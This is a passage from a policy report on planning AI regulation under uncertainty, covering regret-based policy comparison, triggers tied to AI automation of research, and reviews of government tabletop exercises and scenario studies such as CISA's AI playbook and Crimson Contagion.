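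The dormant law therefore scores higher on average than immediate licensing only if the chance of timely activation is above 50 percent. That threshold rises to two in three if there is also a one in five chance of a false alarm, in which a minister activates the law in a plateau and lowers its score by 30 points.

None of the options scores above 50 if powerful models are released openly. Regret scores don't show this because they only compare policies with one another, so a policy can have zero regret in a future where it does very badly. The team should look for measures that work whatever developers do, such as helping hospitals and power companies fix software flaws quickly.

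This government might impose the reporting duty, hire evaluators and pass the dormant law now. It would also prepare the licensing office and its criteria, and watch for signs that one of the fast futures is arriving.

### When people dispute the scores or the values

Robust decision making compares policies across thousands of possible futures, instead of the few that fit in a single table. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out the approach in a 2003 RAND book, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Analysts use scenario discovery to find the conditions in which a proposed policy fails. They then design policies that do better in those conditions, test them in the same way, and show decision-makers the trade-offs that remain.

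If people dispute the scores, the analysts can put everyone's numbers into the runs. If any score in the table might be wrong by up to 10 points in either direction, public testing still has a lower maximum regret than licensing in 80 percent of the possible combinations, and licensing still has the better average in 73 percent. Which of these two policies has the lower maximum regret depends on only four of the twelve scores: those of the reporting duty and licensing in the plateau, and those of public testing and licensing when a few firms race ahead. If the government cares most about regret, its experts don't need to agree on the other eight.

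RAND researchers used the method with a water agency in southern California. The agency's plan did badly mainly when the climate became drier, less rain soaked into the ground, and imported water ran short. People who disagreed about how likely that was could still agree on what the plan needed to withstand. Disputes over values are harder. Analysts can report safety, cost and other goals separately without making everyone accept a common score, but somebody still has to choose between them.

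Assumption-based planning looks for the assumptions that could wreck a plan, and doesn't require planners to score policies. Besides choosing signposts, planners devise shaping actions to help keep each vulnerable assumption true and hedging actions to prepare for its failure. Licensing, for example, depends on developers being unable to avoid the law by releasing models from abroad. The government could shape that assumption by agreeing common rules with its main trading partners, and hedge against its failure by strengthening cyber defences. Officials who would score licensing very differently can agree on both actions. But the method starts from a plan, so it can't help people with different goals choose between plans.

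Adaptive pathways arrange policies in a sequence. Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel and colleagues described a leading version in 2013, mainly for water management. Planners estimate the conditions under which each measure would stop being good enough, then map the possible routes from one measure to the next. London's long-term plan for flood defence works this way. If the sea rises faster than expected, the authorities can bring forward the larger works instead of writing a new plan.

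Two people who disagree about timing, one expecting fast AI progress next year and the other a plateau, can both support testing now and passing a licensing law that stays dormant until a minister activates it. Their disagreement about values will return when the minister has to activate the law, and by then companies with much to lose will have had years to organise against it.

The sequence also has to allow for slow institutions. *The closing window for AI governance*, the Centre for Future Generations' analysis of its own scenarios, points out that the European Union's AI Act took over three years to pass and will be difficult to amend. It also warns that acting early can commit institutions to rules that don't suit the way AI develops. A government that waited for a signpost before drafting its licensing law might get the law three years too late. To reduce both risks, it could pass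 the basic powers first and leave the technical thresholds to regulations that a minister can change quickly.

### Signposts and triggers

Signposts can indicate that a particular future is becoming more likely, as well as that an assumption is failing. A trigger is the level of a signpost at which someone has agreed to act. In the example, a slowdown in spending on the largest training runs would point to a plateau. A shrinking gap between the best downloadable models and the best private ones would point to fast progress with open release. If AI starts doing a large share of AI research, progress could speed up sharply at the few companies with the strongest models.

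Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing a trigger to suit each policy. A government can wait for signs of trouble in the labour market before helping displaced workers, but the systems that deliver this help take years of legislation and administration, so it has to build them in advance.

As an example of a trigger, they also suggest that planners should revise the assumptions behind futures in which AGI is far away if AI systems substantially automate more than 50 percent of AI research. This trigger sounds precise, and by late 2026 there was enough evidence to try applying it.

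### Has AI automated half of AI research?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents complete research tasks unaided. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) gives the agents' working time, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) describes where the main ideas came from. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) gives the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes, and Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης* gives the share of research and development tasks that Claude led.

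| What "half of AI research" could mean | Evidence from 2026 | Over half? |
|---|---|---|
| Half the code | Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions at Anthropic in September | Yes |
| Half the working time | OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 days for each human working day, or 76% of the total | Yes |
| Half the tasks, unaided | OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those taking four to eight | Not quite |
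| Half the tasks, under light supervision | Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's research and development tasks, up from none in February | No |
| Half the main ideas | OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, but some developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra with an AI agent | Probably not |

A company that wanted to avoid regulation could quote real figures from the last row, and a campaigner who wanted regulation could do the same from the first.

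Each figure also has a weakness. OpenAI acknowledges that its success rate may have risen partly because researchers changed which tasks they delegate. An agent may get much more or much less done in a working day than a person. A version of Claude graded the work in Anthropic's audit, though people checked the results. A rise in merged code also does not mean an equal rise in research output. In a July note on Anthropic, METR (2026) used a standard economic formula to estimate that an eightfold rise in merged code would raise researchers' output about 2.8 times if coding took half of their time before AI. The note's author, Thomas Kwa, assumes that the new code is as good as the old and says that others at METR disagree with his modelling.

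Planners might care most about how much AI contributes to progress. After an investigation at Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. thezvi quotes these conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, including METR's warning that the true speedup could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

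"Most of the acceleration" is much less than most of the progress. If the pace has doubled, half of today's progress would have happened at the old pace. If AI caused 60 percent of the other half, it accounts for 30 percent of the total. Across METR's range, if AI caused between half and all of the acceleration, its share of total progress would be between about 12 and 67 percent, excluding whatever it contributed before October 2025. The best outside investigation to date therefore does not establish whether this version of the trigger has been met.

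### Three verdicts in nine days

Anthropic's own policy contains a similar trigger, which the company had already tried to clarify. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that more dangerous models require, has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. According to the policy's change record (Anthropic, 2026), readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. In April 2026 the company specified that it meant capabilities.

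According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, which would be far over the threshold. Such estimates deserve caution, since METR (2026) had found in May that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report was weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions. METR's estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 that includes the threshold. METR also measured the speed-up against a different period from the one in the policy.

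On 2 November, Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it might be about to reach the threshold. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company had not found that any current model exceeded it. Three days later, when METR published its report, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. If a government had tied a law to this threshold, it could have defended activating the law on any of those dates, or waiting.

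Outsiders could not settle the matter because of Anthropic's redactions. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That is a reason to keep the data from the public, but a testing institute with secure premises could still examine it.

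### Writing a trigger that officials can apply

A usable trigger specifies what to measure, who measures it, the level that counts, and who must then do what by when. For the dormant licensing law, it might read:

*Every three months, the testing institute draws a random sample of research tasks of four to eight hours from the records of each leading developer. Its staff judge how many of them AI completed unaided. If the share is at least 50 percent at any developer in two successive quarters, the minister must decide within 30 days whether to activate the law, and publish the reasons.*

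The sample includes tasks that people did themselves, so a developer can't change the result just by delegating easier tasks. The institute needs legal access to the records, and the reporting duty could provide that access. The duty scored badly on its own in the fast futures, but without it the government would have to trust whatever figures companies chose to publish. OpenAI has called for a requirement that AI companies publicly report such indicators.

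The level also has to allow for preparation time. OpenAI's figure for tasks of this length rose from 13 percent in March 2026 to 35 percent in October, or about three points a month. At that rate, it would reach 50 percent around March 2027. If the government started setting up a licensing office then and took nine months, the office would open in December 2027. To have it ready by March, the government would have had to start in June 2026, when the figure was at about 22 percent on the same straight line. The OpenAI figure covers only delegated tasks, so the institute's own measure could be lower, but the same method would apply.

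Sarma and colleagues nevertheless warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, without any dramatic change in policy. They argue that thresholds are hard to set in advance, that people will dispute their significance, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. They would rather use indicators to keep assessing the situation.

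The warning applies less to a trigger that only forces a decision. Under the rule above, the minister must consider activating the law but can decline. A second rule should prompt a decision on whether to withdraw the law, for example by requiring a review if the share hasn't risen for a year. Otherwise, a government that activated it on a false alarm might never get round to withdrawing it.

A precise rule can miss important changes. Developers could divide long tasks into shorter ones that fall outside the sample, and AI could transform research in a way that the measure doesn't capture. The institute should therefore also be able to call for a decision based on other evidence, as long as it publishes that evidence.

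### Does regret favour timid policies?

The table only partly supports critics' complaint that maximum regret favors policies that aren't very good at anything. The reporting duty is the mildest of the three policies and has by far the highest maximum regret, because doing too little when a few firms race ahead is also a serious mistake.

But a fourth policy might score 60, 45, 60 and 20. It would do worse than public testing in three of the four futures and have the lowest average of all. Its maximum regret would be only 35, though, which is lower than that of any original option, so a government that followed the rule mechanically would adopt it.

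The rule also doesn't account for probability. Licensing's regret of 50 comes entirely from the plateau. If the plateau has only a 10 percent chance and the other futures share the rest equally, the expected score is 68.5 for licensing and 59.5 for public testing. Choosing public testing to avoid regret would then lower the expected score by nine points, a large loss for protection against an unlikely outcome.

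METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident, because its view had changed several times as more data arrived. This finding makes a plateau by late 2027 less likely, but it is weaker evidence about the early 2030s, when a licensing law passed now could still be in force.

Comparing regret is more useful for finding a policy's weaknesses than for choosing between policies. Here it showed the problem with licensing in a plateau, which led to the dormant law. With a 10 percent chance of a plateau, the dormant law has an expected score of 68.3 if the minister acts in time, almost the same as immediate licensing. Whether the dormant law is too cautious then depends mostly on whether people believe the minister would act.

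### The political choices inside the scores

The score of 40 for licensing in the plateau combines at least two judgements, one about how well the policy protects people and one about how much they lose because some products and companies never appear. Suppose all three policies score 80 for protection, because there is little to protect against. For avoiding that loss, the reporting duty scores 100, public testing 60 and licensing 0. Averaging the two scores with equal weights gives the original 90, 70 and 40.

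If the weights make no difference in the other futures, licensing has a lower maximum regret than public testing once protection counts for more than 60 percent of the total. No evidence about AI can establish whether protection should count for 55 percent or 65 percent, so an analyst who used equal weights without saying so would have made that decision for the minister.

Some harms are easier to see than others. Sarma and colleagues point out that people will notice a disaster that follows from weak preparation and will know whom to blame, whereas nobody can count the inventions that premature regulation prevented. Compliance costs may also favour large companies over start-ups, and a single score can hide one group's loss behind another's gain. The claim that preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much can justify almost any precaution if taken far enough.

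Policymakers still make these choices when they leave out the numbers. A minister who announces that licensing "strikes the right balance" has weighed protection against cost, but nobody can check how. As with a risk index, the team should publish the separate scores and the weight at which its recommendation changes. It should also ask people who would gain and people who would lose from each policy to fill in the table independently. If start-ups give licensing 15 in the plateau and victims of cyberattacks give it 70, the government should report both scores, because the average of 42.5 would represent neither group.

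## How governments have used the exercises

A government can compare its options carefully and then act on none of them. Sponsors often say that an exercise "informed" a decision, which may mean only that the exercise happened before the decision. Showing that it caused a change requires some idea of what the government would have done without it. It helps to know whether officials had already planned the decision, and whether the outcome reflects anything they didn't know before the exercise.

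### CISA's playbook

The clearest case involving AI is modest. In June 2024, the American cyber defence agency, CISA, and a group of technology companies worked through a simulated security incident involving an AI system. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), the exercise helped CISA learn whom to contact in the private sector during such an incident, and companies learned whom to contact in government. In a second exercise, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tested a draft playbook, according to the web page for CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

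CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025. It explains how companies can share information about AI incidents and what the agency may do with it. About 150 specialists had taken part in the two exercises.

CISA was already developing a playbook when it held the first exercise, so the exercises didn't cause it to write one. They probably improved the contents, since officials learned in the first exercise whom to call and could correct the draft after the second. Companies follow the playbook voluntarily, and its publication doesn't show that they share information any faster. CISA's director promised regular updates, but in September 2025 the agency's page still listed only the two original exercises.

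### British, Canadian and OECD scenarios

In 2023 the Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030. According to its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, the office worked quickly so that the scenarios could inform the AI Safety Summit that November, and it deliberately left out largely benign futures. The scenarios are an annex to *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) that does not represent government policy.

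The summit gave the scenarios a deadline and an audience, but no particular decision depended on them. Even the AI Safety Institute, which Britain launched at the time of the summit, grew out of a taskforce that ministers had set up earlier that year.

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science replaced its earlier scenarios with *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). In the foreword, the chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, writes that officials across government have used the earlier scenarios to stress-test policies, but she doesn't name any of them.

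The new report includes a case study from the health department, which assumed that AI would be highly capable and kept only the three scenarios in which it is. The department then refined these with the help of interviews with clinicians, regulators and others. One of the two scenarios it dropped, Open Frontier, describes a future that hospitals could well face, in which progress slows but AI still does harm that security measures struggle to contain. The case study explains how the department improved its scenarios but does not describe any change to health policy.

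The scenarios may still have influenced decisions. Officials can drop an unpublished plan after finding that it would fail in one scenario, and departments rarely announce this. To find out whether they did, the government could ask each department to record one decision that it changed, delayed or confirmed after using the scenarios, and why.

Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, hosted an exercise in March 2025 with a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI). About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives spent a day on five scenarios, ranging from a stall in AI progress to a superintelligence that nobody can control. The main conclusion of *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) is that governments must start preparing now, including for the possibility that somebody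 builds AGI or superintelligence within five years.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota address their executive summary to governments in general. They recommend, among other things, preventing anyone anywhere from developing AGI until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable, which Canada could not do alone. They suggest that countries like Canada could lay the foundations for an agreement that the leading AI powers might join later, but in the summary they don't assign this work to a department or set a date. They call their findings preliminary and hope to prompt more detailed planning, so it may be unfair to expect a decision yet.

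The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, is further removed from decisions. Its Expert Group on AI Futures held a scenario exercise in November 2023, and the OECD says the group is meant to give governments the knowledge and tools to develop AI policy. The OECD can't pass laws, so its work takes effect only when a member government acts on it. By then it is hard to separate the work's influence from that of everything else the officials have read. People also carry ideas between organisations when they change jobs, and Cass-Beggs was head of strategic foresight at the OECD before he joined CIGI.

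### Soldiers, legislators and companies

The US Army moved much faster. In September 2025 its civilian head, Dan Driscoll, invited about 15 chief executives to a tabletop exercise on the Army's practical problems. The Army then launched Project ARIA. It put a senior official, David Fitzgerald, in charge (Song, 2026, *Army leaders seeking new nominations for AI-enabled solutions through Project ARIA*). One team is building tools to automate budgeting, another is developing a way to deliver AI models to soldiers in the field, and a third is using AI to predict which spare parts a depot will need (U.S. Army, 2026, *Harnessing AI for the future*).

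In April 2026, 14 technology executives came to the Pentagon for a second exercise, in which an enemy's AI attacked Army networks faster than people could respond. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) reports that Christopher Eubank, the general in charge of Army Cyber Command, left with 19 points to work on. The Army planned to test promising tools within 30 to 90 days.

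The Army says the first exercise launched the project, which is believable because the host could commit money and people himself. But in the second exercise the Army asked which existing AI tools would help its defenders, and many of the players' companies sell such tools. Players answering that question were unlikely to conclude that the Army should spend the money on something else. Eubank replies that none of his 19 points was a specific product, which addresses the charge of favouritism but not the complaint that the question was too narrow.

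In July 2026, members of two committees of the House of Representatives also took part in an exercise, playing American officials in a crisis over Taiwan. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, hosted it, according to SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack*. An AI agent trained on public documents about Chinese and American cyber strategy simulated the attacks, and the members had to decide which ports, railways and other networks to defend first.

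Michael McCaul, who led the members who took part, says in a press release from the House Committee on Homeland Security that the United States must gain a decisive lead in the AI race. He also suggests exploring whether to include cyber weapons in military sales to other countries. Members of Congress could turn that idea into law, but the press release doesn't mention a bill. The committee had received extensive briefings from AI companies beforehand, including a demonstration by Anthropic in May, so it is hard to tell which opinions came from the game.

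Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately working through the public and political revolt they think would follow an AI catastrophe. They think regulation has no chance of passing now, but they want to shape the laws politicians would then turn to. OpenAI said its exercises cover a range of scenarios and it doesn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

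These companies know that timing matters. After a disaster, legislators will want a bill within weeks and will probably start from an existing draft. A ministry that has played through the same disaster in an exercise and drafted its own bill will depend less on the companies' draft.

### Proud Prophet

Advocates of wargames often cite Proud Prophet, a nuclear game that the National Defense University ran in June 1983. The State Department, the CIA and several military commands took part. According to the Hoover Institution, the designers included issues of interest to the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger.

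The usual account of its influence comes largely from Paul Bracken's 2012 book *The Second Nuclear Age*. In this account, Weinberger secretly took part, limited nuclear strikes failed to stop the simulated war, and half a billion people died in the first exchanges. Bracken writes that the Reagan administration then abandoned ideas such as limited nuclear war and softened its language.

If Weinberger did take part, he saw the results first-hand and didn't have to rely on a report, which makes the account plausible. But the public evidence is thin. According to War Room, the Defense Department has declassified the after-action report only with heavy redactions, so outsiders can't trace a change in the war plans to the game.

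The softer language may also have had other causes. Ronald Reagan had said in April 1982, more than a year before the game, that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. In October 1983 he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him depressed. The game may well have impressed the people who played it, but the public record doesn't establish that it changed American nuclear planning.

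### Crimson Contagion

The evidence about Crimson Contagion is much better. The American health department, HHS, ran this series of influenza pandemic exercises in 2019. A presentation by the City of Chicago (2019) lists a tabletop exercise for HHS staff in January, another for Chicago and Illinois in April, a seminar for federal agencies and states in May, and the main exercise from 13 to 16 August. As HuffPost describes the scenario, tourists spread a new influenza from China. By the time the authorities declared a pandemic, 47 days after the first outbreak, they expected 110 million Americans to fall ill.

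Federal agencies were confused about who was leading the response, and states didn't know which channels to use to request or report information. HHS wrote up the lessons in its *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019), dated October. The final version, *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), is dated January, the month Covid-19 cases began to appear in the United States.

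Congress's audit office, the GAO, later asked what agencies had done about the findings. According to GAO's *Biodefense* (2021), HHS officials said they hadn't been able to address the findings because they were busy responding to the real pandemic. Officials at FEMA, the emergency management agency, said they couldn't put solutions in place before the response began.

Bad timing explains part of the failure. Nobody could have rebuilt the country's supply of protective equipment in five months, but deciding which agency leads costs less and should take less time. Some of the problems were also much older. After an anthrax exercise in 2010, the Department of Homeland Security noted that state and local authorities needed to know more about what information each federal agency required. Nine years later, Crimson Contagion again exposed confusion about sharing information.

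GAO counted 74 biological threat exercises between 2009 and 2019 that involved more than one federal agency. It found that the agencies did not routinely work together to monitor the results, and in some cases they had written no report or couldn't find one.

Officials replied that lessons from exercises and real outbreaks had led to new plans and steady improvement since the 2009 influenza pandemic. During Covid-19, for example, HHS and FEMA staff worked together in one coordination centre. GAO did not check whether agencies had acted on each finding, so they may have already fixed some of the problems it lists as examples.

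Crimson Contagion also did not cover bringing Americans home from abroad, a task that HHS faced almost at once and had not practised for a pandemic. When the first flight from Wuhan arrived at the quarantine facility, HHS agencies were unsure who was in charge.

### What helps a finding survive

| Condition | CISA's playbook | Crimson Contagion |
|---|---|---|
| A decision-maker with the power to act | CISA could publish the playbook itself | Several agencies shared the work and were unsure who led |
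| A decision or document due soon | CISA expected to publish by the end of 2024 | Agencies reviewed some plans every two or three years, but not all of them on schedule |
| An owner for each finding | One CISA team led the work on the playbook | Agencies had no routine way to track findings together |
| A date for checking progress | The planned publication date, which CISA missed by weeks | The pandemic began before HHS and FEMA had acted |
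| A repeat exercise | The second exercise tested the draft | The pandemic came first |

A date tied to a budget or a law matters because a government may have to wait a year to act on a finding that arrives a week after the budget closes. Repeating the exercise tests whether the remedy works, which a progress report can't do.

Two cases cannot show that these conditions cause a government to act. CISA had the easier task, because writing a voluntary guide takes far less money and agreement than reorganising a national pandemic response. Governments may be more likely to assign owners and deadlines to findings that are easy to act on. A government could test whether owners and deadlines make a difference by assigning them to a random half of the findings from its next few exercises, then comparing how many findings in each half it had acted on a year later.

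### A finding on one page

Here is how the testing institute could write up one result of its Friday-night game. All the details are invented.

| Finding 3 | No official can delay the release of a dangerous model |
|---|---|
| **What happened** | In five of six plays, the players had still not found an official with the power to stop Monday's release by Saturday night. In the sixth, the chief executive agreed to wait. |
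| **Check outside the game** | The department's lawyers confirmed on 8 January 2027 that no official has this power. |
| **What remains unknown** | How often such an emergency will arise, and whether developers would obey an order |
| **Decision** | Whether to add a power to delay releases by up to 14 days to the AI bill |
| **Who decides, and when** | The technology minister, by 26 February. Parliament starts amending the bill on 15 March. |
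| **Owner** | Priya Shah, the institute's head of legal affairs, who will draft the clause by 5 February |
| **Until the law changes** | By 29 January, the director will ask each leading developer to promise in writing to wait 72 hours if the institute raises an alarm. |
| **Objection** | Two players from industry said that 14 days could hand the market to a foreign rival. They proposed a limit of three days. |
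| **Follow-up** | On 1 June, the institute will tell the parliamentary committee what the minister decided and why. |
| **Repeat** | In September, different officials will face a surprise emergency on a public holiday. They pass if they obtain a delay within two hours. |

The minister can still say no, but the page makes it hard to avoid answering, because a committee will ask for an answer on a known date. The lawyers' check also stops critics from dismissing the finding as the product of a game. An institute with 40 findings should write pages only for the few that need a minister, because a minister sent 40 pages would read none of them. It should give the other findings to officials who can act on their own.

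### Who pays and who plays

A foundation that pays for an exercise may have firm views about AI. Smith and colleagues' report on 26 games about loss of control lists gifts made or recommended by seven donors, including Good Ventures, Longview and Founders Pledge. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings. It used its own resources, which include unrestricted gifts, to pay for the games that Smith and colleagues ran on societal warfare.

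Donors can influence which crises researchers study, even if they never influence a finding. A government that relies on donated games could end up with twenty about rogue AI and none about, for example, an automated system that wrongly stops people's benefits. Donors can fairly reply that without them there might be no games about rogue AI. The government can draw up its own list of subjects and pay for the ones that nobody else will fund.

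The choice of participants also affects which problems come up. The Government Office for Science names 16 outside experts who advised on or reviewed its 2026 scenarios. Most work at universities or research institutes, and two work for technology companies, Google DeepMind and IBM. None is listed as representing a trade union, though job losses are one of the six uncertainties behind the scenarios. The health department examined the effects on patients' experience but doesn't list patients among the groups it consulted. The exercises that Shamir and colleagues describe in Germany, the Netherlands and France were for senior officials.

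Organisers can reply that a crisis game needs the people who would make the decisions in a real crisis, and that a larger group would get less done. The Government Office for Science also encourages readers to ask how citizens and people in other countries would see its scenarios, but the research on role-playing suggests that imagining how other people would react is a poor way to predict it. A nurse or a union official could help write the scenario, even if only ministers and their advisers play the game.

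### Exercises with a conclusion in mind

An organiser may already favour a conclusion. CIGI's Global AI Risks Initiative, which ran the Canadian workshop with the Privy Council Office, exists to advance international governance of AI, and the workshop report recommends more international cooperation. The initiative's staff also wrote the background paper that participants received in advance. The recommendation may still be right, but the government would learn more from hearing the host's view challenged than confirmed. The government could invite a second organisation that expects the opposite result to help write the scenarios.

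Organisers can also disclose which decisions they have already made. The Army, for example, could have described its second exercise as a search for AI tools, and held a separate one on whether AI was the best way to defend its networks.

### Secrecy

Secrecy makes all of this harder to check. HHS marked its draft report on Crimson Contagion "For Official Use Only", and the final report became public through a freedom-of-information request. Reporters had to leave the House war game before play began. Two companies in the Army's second exercise asked officials not to name them, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026).

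Some of this secrecy is justified, because legislators speak more candidly without reporters present and a detailed list of weaknesses would help an attacker. The Canadian workshop used the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it, so they could speak candidly and still share the conclusions.

When findings really are dangerous to publish, a government can give the full text to an auditor with security clearance and publish only the number of findings, the office responsible for each, and that office's deadline for acting. An attacker would learn very little from that list, and the public could see which offices missed their deadlines.
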